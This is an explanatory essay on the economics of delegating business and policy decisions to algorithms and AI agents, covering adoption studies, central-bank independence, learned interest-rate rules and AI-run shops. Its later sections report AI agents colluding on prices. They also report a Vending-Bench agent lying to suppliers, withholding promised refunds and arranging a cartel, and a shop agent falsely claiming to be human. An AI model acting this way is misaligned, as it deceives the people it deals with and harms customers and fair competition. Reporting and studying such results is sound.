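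An ordering algorithm that reduces waste could hurt rivals in the same way, but a pricing algorithm that raises its owner's prices could help them. The penalty for not adopting a cost-cutting algorithm could also be smaller or shorter than the penalty for not adopting robots, because a firm that is losing sales can often rent the same software within weeks. The Spanish and French results are good evidence that holding back from automation can hurt a firm, but they can't show how much a firm would lose by holding back from automated management.

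### AI and the growth of firms

Studies of AI are closer to the subject, but they usually count firms that use it for any purpose. The Danish study recorded how many business functions used AI, but not what each use was meant to achieve. Estimates of adoption also depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. *From the firm- to the application-level* cites an American survey in which fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2018. It also cites an American survey of corporate executives in 2025–26, in which more than half had invested in AI.

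*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) summarises research showing that firms that invest more in AI tend to grow faster in sales, employment and market value. This pattern appears mostly among large firms that were already ahead. If their rivals' sales grew more slowly, these firms gained market share, but their growth may have come before the AI investment.

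*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that, from 2016 to 2025, large American companies that used more AI had a higher Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. The relationship became much weaker when the analysis controlled for permanent differences between companies and for events that affected all of them in a given year. This suggests that highly valued companies were more likely to adopt AI, rather than that AI increased their value.

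A steady effect of AI on growth also does not easily explain the differences in staff numbers. Outside the technology sector, companies with deep AI integration had about 20% more employees than those with minimal use, while companies in between had 2% to 6% fewer. In the technology sector, headcount rose with each level of adoption, and companies at the highest level had 36% more employees than minimal users.

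*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines which listed companies bought OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT and when. It uses accumulated spending on sales and administration as a measure of assets such as brands and organisational know-how. A company with about twice as much of this spending per employee was roughly 1.4 percentage points more likely to become a customer in a given year. The estimate halved, and could have been due to chance, when technology companies and others that do a lot of research were excluded. Even so, early adopters were not a random sample of companies.

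The productivity gains that executives perceived from AI in the 2025–26 survey are also weak evidence of delegation, because they came through innovation and demand, which need not involve delegating any management decisions.

### Telling firms what their competitors do

Because it is difficult to assign AI to a firm's competitors at random, researchers can instead randomize which firms learn that their competitors use it. In *The Innovation Race* (2025), Cullen, Faia and colleagues did this with about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. They asked each firm how many of its competitors had adopted AI and robotics, then gave half the firms the correct figures. Most firms had substantially underestimated how many competitors had adopted these technologies.

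Firms that received the information raised their forecasts of competitors' future adoption and planned to adopt more robotics themselves. But Cullen (2025) reports no significant effect on their adoption of AI. Since the information changed firms' expectations, the null result doesn't simply mean that they ignored it.

This counts against the idea that firms rush to adopt AI as soon as they learn that competitors have it, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. If 20% of 1,500 uninformed firms and 22% of 1,500 informed firms planned to adopt AI, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, so an experiment of this size would usually miss a true effect of 2 points. Firms can also report plans without committing to them, and may later change them.

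The increase for robotics is harder to interpret because the experiment told firms how common the technology was, not how well it performed. Firms might have feared losing sales to automated competitors, or they might have taken those competitors' purchases as a sign that robots work, as in an information cascade.

Menkhoff ran a similar experiment with German firms, randomly giving them information about either documented productivity gains from AI or adoption in their industry. Both kinds of information raised firms' beliefs about what AI could do for productivity but left them just as uncertain. A year later, the information had made adoption more likely among firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. That makes sense, because informing someone with little authority is unlikely to change what the firm buys. But a result for one group of firms is weaker evidence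 than an increase across the whole sample.

The news about competitors also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices, perhaps because they expected tougher competition. Firms that did not yet use AI became more optimistic about their business. If they had feared a competitive penalty, they should have become more pessimistic. They may have taken their competitors' adoption as a sign that AI would soon help them too.

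Rariga, an economist at the European Central Bank, and her co-authors discuss another possibility, that AI is worth more to each firm when others use it, since firms can learn from each other and find suppliers and staff who know the technology. Adoption could then spread from firm to firm without hurting those that wait, and they might even get a better product with fewer mistakes.

### Four ways a policy can spread between countries

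Governments have delegated too few decisions to algorithms for a statistical study. But they have delegated many to independent officials, and political scientists have developed ways to find out why one government follows another in doing so.

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, distinguish four mechanisms:

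| Mechanism | Why a country follows others | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger country or lender rewards or punishes it | Countries that depend most on that power adopt the policy it favours |
| Competition | It fears losing trade or investment | Countries adopt after their closest economic rivals do |
| Learning | Others' experience changes its view of what works | Adoption rises after the policy succeeds elsewhere |
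| Emulation | The policy has come to seem proper, or respected peers have it | Adoption follows shared culture or expert networks, after allowing for the other three |

A fifth possibility is that each government decides independently, which Simmons and colleagues treat as the null hypothesis. Privatisation, open capital markets and democracy all spread along S-shaped curves but, as with software, the shape of the curve doesn't show why they spread.

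Emulation is the closest of these to imitation, while learning relies on evidence, but the two can be hard to distinguish. In one article in the collection, Lee and Strang found that rich countries cut public employment after seeing evidence that such cuts helped an economy, but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. These countries learned mostly from evidence that supported their existing beliefs.

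Competition can also spread a policy that doesn't work. Simmons and colleagues point out that a country can lose investment if investors believe a rival's policy is better, even if it performs no better. They also criticise the common use of trade openness as a measure of competitive pressure, because an open economy has no rival to catch up with if none of its competitors has adopted the policy. Another article in the collection used a better test and found that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors after their main competitors had signed them.

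### Independent central banks

An independent central bank can set interest rates without the government's approval. Few central banks had much independence in the 1970s, but by the early 2000s independence had become the international standard. Romelli (2021), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, tracked central bank laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2017. Countries tended to move towards the level of independence in their region, and were more likely to reform after receiving a loan from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble.

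According to a summary in Economic Policy, reforms also followed periods of high inflation and decisions to join a currency union. They did not follow banking, currency or debt crises, so a general sense of emergency is an unlikely cause. Outside pressure and inflation mattered more in developing countries, and domestic politics mattered more in advanced ones.

Some of these patterns fit one mechanism better than the others. The European Union requires countries to make their central banks independent before they adopt the euro, so imitation isn't needed to explain those reforms. A reform after high inflation could be an independent response to a problem at home. The effect of IMF loans looks like coercion, although Simmons and colleagues cite research showing that governments often want the IMF to impose conditions so they can blame it for unpopular reforms. Regional convergence is the most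 ambiguous, because neighbouring countries often suffer inflation at the same time, which creates the same reflection problem as with shops.

In *Globalization Pressures and the State*, Polillo and Guillén (2005) tried to separate these influences using data on 71 countries in the 1990s. Governments were more likely to make their central banks independent if they relied more on foreign trade, foreign investment and loans from international lenders. They also tended to follow the example of countries they traded with and countries that had a similar position in world trade.

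The finding about similar positions is more useful for judging whether competition spreads delegation, because two countries that sell the same goods to the same buyers are rivals, whereas reliance on trade in general doesn't show who competes with whom. But officials in such countries may also copy each other because they regard each other as peers. The evidence therefore supports pressure from lenders and influence between countries more firmly than it supports competition in particular.

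McNamara (2002) argues that governments made central banks independent mainly to gain legitimacy. She questions both how serious the inflation problem was and whether independent central banks produced better economic results. In her account, independence had come to look modern and responsible, which was valuable to leaders in uncertain times. DiMaggio and Powell described this kind of institutional copying.

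Her argument depends on how much evidence governments had when they made their decisions. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, had found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew no more slowly. That gave a finance minister who read it some reason to expect a benefit, even if public dislike of inflation had produced both the low inflation and the independent central banks. A government that copied the policy because of a misleading correlation would have been learning poorly, but it would still have been acting on evidence rather than for appearances. Both probably happened, and it is hard to tell them apart from the order in which countries adopted the policy.

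### How delegating to officials differs from delegating to algorithms

The case of central banks shows that governments can delegate an important economic decision within a few decades, partly through the influence of lenders and other governments. It is less useful for predicting whether they will delegate decisions to AI, because officials and algorithms do different jobs.

According to *Central Banks*, a work on the legal and political theory of central banking, independent central bankers typically serve long, fixed terms, can lose their posts only for serious misconduct, and receive only very general guidance. An algorithm needs a precise goal beforehand, whereas a committee with a vague instruction to keep prices stable can decide what that means in a pandemic.

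The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018) reviews the conditions that Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed for handing power to unelected officials. The goal should be clear, easy to monitor and supported by parties over time, and the available tools should be likely to achieve it. Two further conditions are that politicians would struggle to keep their promises without delegation and that officials would not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses. Tucker admits that governments almost never set a truly clear goal. Officials can use judgement to fill that gap and explain themselves to parliament afterwards, which a formula cannot do.

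Governments also often delegate to AI systems for different reasons than they delegate to central banks. Central bank independence is meant to make a promise of low inflation believable, and an AI system that a minister can adjust or switch off would add little to such a promise. Governments that adopt AI agents, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do, mostly hope for speed and lower costs. Foreign investors who care whether a central bank is independent may not care whether a government uses AI to process paperwork.

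Taking a decision back from software would also differ from taking one back from a central bank. A parliament could end its central bank's independence by changing a law, and the same economists could go on advising whoever then set the interest rate, but a ministry that had relied on software might no longer have staff who could advise on the decision.

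## Simulated economies and trial businesses run by AI

There is no record of how a country fares when a machine-learning model sets its interest rate. Economists therefore build a simulated economy, let an algorithm set policy in it, and compare the results with those of a standard rule or a real central bank. They can run the same recession thousands of times without harming anyone, but every result depends on their assumptions about how firms and households respond. Trials of AI-run shops avoid some of these assumptions because their customers are real, but there have been few such trials, and people have helped with most of them.

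### How an algorithm learns an interest-rate rule

Reinforcement learning finds a rule by trial and error. An algorithm observes the state of a system, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its rule to earn more in future. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, applied this to the Federal Reserve. The state consists of the two figures that the Taylor rule uses, inflation (π) and output relative to its potential (y). The action is an interest rate of zero or more. The reward is the negative of a loss,

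L = 0.5(π − 2)² + 0.5y².

With inflation of 4% and output 1% below potential, the loss is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Training adds a penalty for misses of more than two points.

The simulated economy is a pair of equations for inflation and output, which the researchers estimated from American data for 1987 to 2007. They made one version with straight-line relationships and another with small neural networks, which can capture curved ones. Training then repeats a short cycle:

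1. The current rule picks an interest rate, plus some random noise so that the algorithm also tries rates it would not otherwise choose.
2. The equations produce the next quarter's inflation and output, including random shocks.
3. A second network, called the critic, updates its estimate of the long-run loss that follows each choice.
4. The algorithm shifts the rule towards rates with a lower estimated loss.

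Each run ends after 50 quarters, or sooner if inflation and output are both within 0.3 points of target. Each set-up gets 500 runs. The algorithm has no access to the equations themselves.

The simplest rule learned in the neural-network economy was

i = 0.86 + 1.35π + 0.78y.

The Taylor rule in the same form is 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y. In the earlier example, with inflation of 4% and output 1% above potential, it gives 7.5%, while the learned rule gives about 7.0%. But when the same algorithm trained in the straight-line economy, it learned a rule that gives 11.7%. Both economies came from the same 20 years of data, so the choice of equations alone changed the recommended interest rate by almost five percentage points.

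### How well the learned rules did

Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed 1987 to 2007 in each simulated economy, replacing the Fed's decisions with each rule in turn. They also tried the simpler learned rules in 11 economic models built by other researchers. In the table, lower numbers are better. The last column gives the average variance of inflation and output, relative to the Taylor rule.

| Rule | Loss, straight-line economy | Loss, neural-network economy | Variance, 11 other models |
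|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed's actual rate | 1.91 | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 | 1.00 |
| Taylor rule with double the response to output | 2.21 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Learned in straight-line economy, current data | 1.80 | – | 0.88 |
| Same, plus the previous quarter's data | 1.87 | – | 0.79 |
| Learned in neural-network economy, current data | – | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Same, plus the previous quarter's data | – | 1.24 | 0.81 |
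| Best curved rule learned in neural-network economy | – | 1.04 | Not tested |

In the neural-network economy, simple learned rules cut the loss by more than 35% compared with the Fed's actual rate, and nonlinear ones cut it by more than 43%. In the linear economy, the reduction was 2% to 6%. Even in the neural-network economy, one standard rule had a loss only 9% higher than that of the best simple learned rule.

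The Taylor rule scores terribly there because, oddly, raising the interest rate in that economy increases inflation when output is below potential. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this reflects the 1990s, when the American economy recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. A rule trained on such data may learn to exploit a coincidence, and testing it on the same two decades used to derive the equations would not reveal the mistake.

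In the 11 other models, which are a better test, three of the four rules tested beat the Taylor rule by 12% to 21% on average. The fourth did 11% worse, although it had the lowest loss of any simple rule in the neural-network economy. The curved rules, which had produced the largest gains, were too complex to test in these models.

### When people respond to the rule

The Lucas critique is the argument, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when policy changes.

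Suppose output is 2% below potential, and past data show that each point of inflation above 2% raises output by half a point. With inflation at 2%, the loss is 2.0. An algorithm that minimises the loss in a simulation based on these data will choose inflation of 2.8%, which brings simulated output to 1.6% below potential and cuts the loss by 20%, to 1.6. But the past relationship held only because people expected 2% inflation and were surprised when it was higher. Once they expect 2.8%, output in the actual economy falls back to 2% below potential while inflation stays at 2.8%, and the loss is about 2.3, 16% higher than at the start.

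Hinterlang and Tänzer kept their equations fixed during training, so their main results are open to this objection. They argue that the effect should be small, because the Fed was already aiming for low and stable inflation in those years and people may adjust their expectations slowly. This argument is reasonable for a rule close to Taylor's, but less so for one that sets 11.7% where Taylor's gives 7.5%. Most of the 11 other models deal with the problem directly, since the people in them look ahead and take the new rule into account.

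These models assume that people understand the economy well, whereas real households have to learn. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, made the household the learner and gave the central bank and government fixed rules. The household knows only its own preferences and learns by trial and error how much to spend, save and work. It could learn the behaviour suited to either of the model's two long-run inflation rates, even under combinations of policies where an older theory of learning ruled this out. But learning could be slow, and the household sometimes drifted away from good behaviour after finding it. If real households are similar, an economy could spend a long time moving from old habits to new ones, and models that use fixed equations or assume perfectly informed people would describe that period poorly.

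### Do more complex methods help?

*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, December 2025) compared several learning methods in a simulated economy with linear relationships, based on American data from 1955 to 2025. Tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, scored best. It divides the possible combinations of inflation, unemployment, output and interest rates into 1,512 boxes. For each box, it stores an estimate of the long-run score for cutting the interest rate by half a percentage point, holding it or raising it by the same amount.

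After each simulated quarter, the method updates the entry for the action it took:

new Q = Q + 0.1 × (r + 0.99 × Q′ − Q).

Q is the old entry, r is the quarter's reward, and Q′ is the best entry for the box the economy moves to. If Q is −600, r is −10 and Q′ is −580, the new estimate is −584.2. The entry moves a tenth of the way there, to −598.4.

Tabular Q-learning averaged −615, against −681 for a method using a deep neural network and −683 for the Taylor rule. But results varied widely between simulations, and the researchers ran only 100 to 200 per method, so the lead over the Taylor rule is about 1.1 to 1.6 standard errors and could easily be luck. Another tabular method came last, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the result. Never changing the interest rate scored within 5% of the Taylor rule, which suggests that interest rates had little effect in this economy.

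Wang and colleagues also trained and tested every method in the same economy. They acknowledge that the ranking measures how well each method solved that economy's equations, not how well it would cope if the real economy changed. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) have designed a harder test in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*. They place a small language model in six economic models, reward it for the simulated outcome instead of a convincing explanation, and plan to check whether a policy learned in one economy works in another. They warn that such a system may learn to do nothing, because the downsides of acting are immediate and the benefits arrive several quarters later.

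### Simulating the Fed's committee

Other researchers use language models to imitate the officials who set interest rates. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed group that votes on rates. An AI agent represents each of the 12 voting members, using that member's biography, known views and recent speeches, along with the economic data available at the time. The agents discuss the economy, then state the rate they want. The chair proposes a rate and the others vote. If a majority votes against it, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

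Across 218 Fed meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated rate was off by an average of 0.083 percentage points. The simulation correctly identified whether the Fed raised, cut or held its rate in 91% of meetings. Always predicting no change would have been right 66% of the time, with an average error of 0.126 points. The simulation's advantage is clearest in the 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate: it got the direction right in 92% of them, compared with 66% for a version of the Taylor rule.

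But the researchers reset the simulation to the Fed's actual rate and latest statement before each meeting, so its errors never accumulated. The language model could also recall 97% of the real decisions when asked directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that it did not rely on this memory, because its errors were about the same for meetings after its training data ended. There were only 22 such meetings, but the argument is plausible because most of the largest errors came at famous meetings whose outcomes the model knew.

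Forecasts made before the event are more convincing, but the first two were wrong. An early version predicted that the Fed would cut interest rates in April 2026 and raise them in June, but the Fed left them unchanged at both meetings. The final version gets both decisions right, but its forecasts were made after the meetings.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 93.75% for a similar system, or 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. The agents also received the odds of a rate change implied by market prices shortly before each meeting. Investors usually have a good idea of the decision by then, so the system would need to be more accurate than those odds to show that the agents' discussion added anything.

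Kazinnik and Sinclair's study can't show whether their simulated committee makes better or worse decisions than the Fed, because it treats whatever the Fed did as the right answer. A system that matched the Fed perfectly would repeat all of its mistakes. In January 2022, with inflation already high, the simulation produced a rate of 0.42%, while the real committee kept its rate near zero. Kazinnik and Sinclair count this among the simulation's 12 largest errors, although raising rates earlier might well have been the better decision.

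The simulation gives some idea of how an AI committee would behave. Discussion made the members more united but no more accurate. Combining their initial opinions with a mechanical voting formula gave a slightly smaller average error than discussion did, 0.075 points, while removing parts of the discussion raised dissent by about 40%. In another experiment, the US president demanded a rate cut of one percentage point. When only the chair was pressured, the committee voted down the chair's proposal and the rate hardly moved. When the demand was public, the members' own preferences shifted and the rate fell by about 0.1 points, although the demand contained no economic information. This may be truer of language models than of officials, but it would matter to any central bank considering delegating decisions to such models.

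### The AI Economist

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to design taxes. The best-known attempt is the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the main version, in which four simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses for income, while a planner set the tax rate for each income bracket. The workers learned to maximise the value of their after-tax income minus the effort of earning it, and the planner learned to maximise a measure of social welfare.

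One such measure was equality multiplied by productivity. If a tax raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6 but reduces productivity by 10%, the score rises by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). A planner with a different measure might reject the same tax.

Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable, because each has to adapt while the other is changing. Zheng and colleagues first let the workers adapt to random taxes, then let the planner start learning. In a simple economy where theory gives the best tax, the planner found that tax. In the larger economy, its taxes beat those from a standard formula by 8% on a welfare measure that gave more weight to poorer workers, and by 12% on equality times productivity. The planner put the highest marginal rates on middle incomes. Skilled workers learned to avoid some tax by shifting income between periods.

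The simulation partly addresses the Lucas critique, because its workers changed their behaviour when taxes changed. But they could respond only in ways the programmers had allowed, so they couldn't emigrate, work for cash or vote against the planner.

Mi and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to 10,000 households in an economy based on American data. All seven learning methods they tested produced higher welfare than older techniques, and the households again learned to avoid tax. Rawat cautions that researchers in this field usually stop training when the policies stop changing, which doesn't prove that the solution is stable. Another simulation, with 100 workers and 10 firms, settled into several very different outcomes, so a finance ministry that ran the same program twice might get two different tax systems.

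### Pricing agents that stop competing

In simulated markets, the main concern has been that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had tabular Q-learning algorithms set prices for two competing firms. Each algorithm had access to both firms' previous prices and was designed only to maximise its own profit. The algorithms had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

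With two firms, the algorithms typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from charging monopoly prices instead of competing. In the price game described earlier, each firm earns £100 by competing and could earn £180 if both charged £40. Achieving 85% of that gain would give each firm £168. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Undercutting was usually unprofitable. With four firms, the algorithms still earned more than half of the available extra profit.

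These algorithms took an average of about 850,000 rounds to settle. With one price change a minute, that would be 590 days, and with one a day, over 2,300 years. Demand and costs stayed the same throughout, while in a real market they would have changed many times. The design of the algorithm also affects prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices ended up much closer to the competitive level when algorithms also estimated what they would have earned at other prices.

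Language models don't need such long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a record of past prices and profits, space for notes, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Within 300 rounds, two such agents reached prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the result. Mentioning that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales led to lower prices, though they stayed above the competitive level. The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war.

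A shop owner who gave a language model an innocent-looking instruction could therefore end up with collusive prices without wanting or noticing them. But the agents in this experiment competed only with each other and used the same model. A rival using a different model, or a human manager who liked to undercut competitors, might have stopped prices from rising.

These experiments also don't measure what happens to a firm that keeps pricing with its managers, because every firm in them uses an algorithm.

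A study by Brusatin and colleagues (2024), which Rawat reviews, comes closer to modelling the spread of delegation. Their simulated economy has 1,000 households, a bank and 120 firms, 100 of which make consumer goods. The researchers replaced the simple pricing and production rule at some of the consumer-goods firms with Q-learning. As more firms used it, total output always rose, though it sometimes became less stable. When each firm learned separately, the learners settled into different strategies, and profits and market power increased. The remaining firms kept following the simple rule, however poorly it served them. Real managers who were losing money would try something else, so the model probably overstates the competitive penalty for not delegating.

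Project Logos, by the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, simulates AI portfolio managers. A simulation like this could test the Bank of England's concern that many agents might sell at the same time, for example by comparing a market in which every manager uses the same language model with one in which the managers are divided among ten different models.

### A shop run by Claude

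In spring 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which a version of its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose products, set prices, contacted suppliers and answered customers. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, stocked the shelves.

The shop lost money, starting with about $1,000 and ending with less than $800. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At one point it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

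Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. For this phase, it used newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs, and added a second agent as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to ordinary procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The AI chief executive helped less. It reduced discounts but approved most requests for lenient treatment. Employees had to stop the agents from agreeing to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

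Customers could still trick the agent. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, including a games console, and it lost about $1,000. An ordinary shop's customers would be less inventive, but it might also face more persistent thieves.

Project Vend shows that an agent can do most of a shopkeeper's office work, and that its results can improve quickly. It doesn't show how the agent compares with a human manager, because there was no similar shop run by a person. Anyone considering such an agent would also need to count the time of the engineers who built its tools and the people who corrected its mistakes.

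### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. In the original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, an agent started with $500 and had to run a vending machine over many months, writing to suppliers, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory. One person who tried the same task finished with $844, but a single attempt is weak evidence about human ability.

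Every model also had some runs that went badly wrong, often after a small misunderstanding such as assuming that a delivery had already arrived. In one run, the agent decided to close the business and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. An owner would care about these failures as much as the average result, because one bad run could bankrupt a real shop.

A harder version followed in November 2025, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demanded refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into an average of about $5,500 over a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Newer models have since replaced both. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

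Part of that $8,000 came from behaviour that could get a real company into trouble. The instructions told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 promised refunds it didn't pay and lied to suppliers about offers from their competitors. In a version where several agents ran competing machines and could write to each other, it persuaded its rivals to agree on prices. This went further than the pricing experiments, where agents kept prices high without any agreement.

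Vending-Bench is a better test of an agent's ability to pursue a goal than of what the agent would earn for an owner. Its customers follow a formula, and it has no courts or competition authority to punish a cartel. A real owner would also lose customers who never got their refunds.

### People who can choose to delegate

None of these simulations includes a manager's initial choice of whether to hand over a decision. Researchers can study that choice in laboratory experiments with real people and real money.

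In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, where people used a pricing algorithm more when they could override it, the algorithm had learned to keep prices high. Yet prices were lower when it was available than when people set every price themselves. The opposite happened when algorithms faced only each other. One possible reason is that people who kept control undercut rivals who had delegated. If so, delegating would put a firm at a disadvantage, and the high prices in simulations where every firm uses an algorithm would be a poor guide to markets where only some do.

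Participants in such experiments play for small sums and have no career to protect, which removes one of the main reasons to copy other managers. But an experimenter can control what participants know about their rivals, which is hard to do with real firms. This would make it easier to run, in a laboratory, the test for imitation described earlier, in which some people learn only how many others have delegated.
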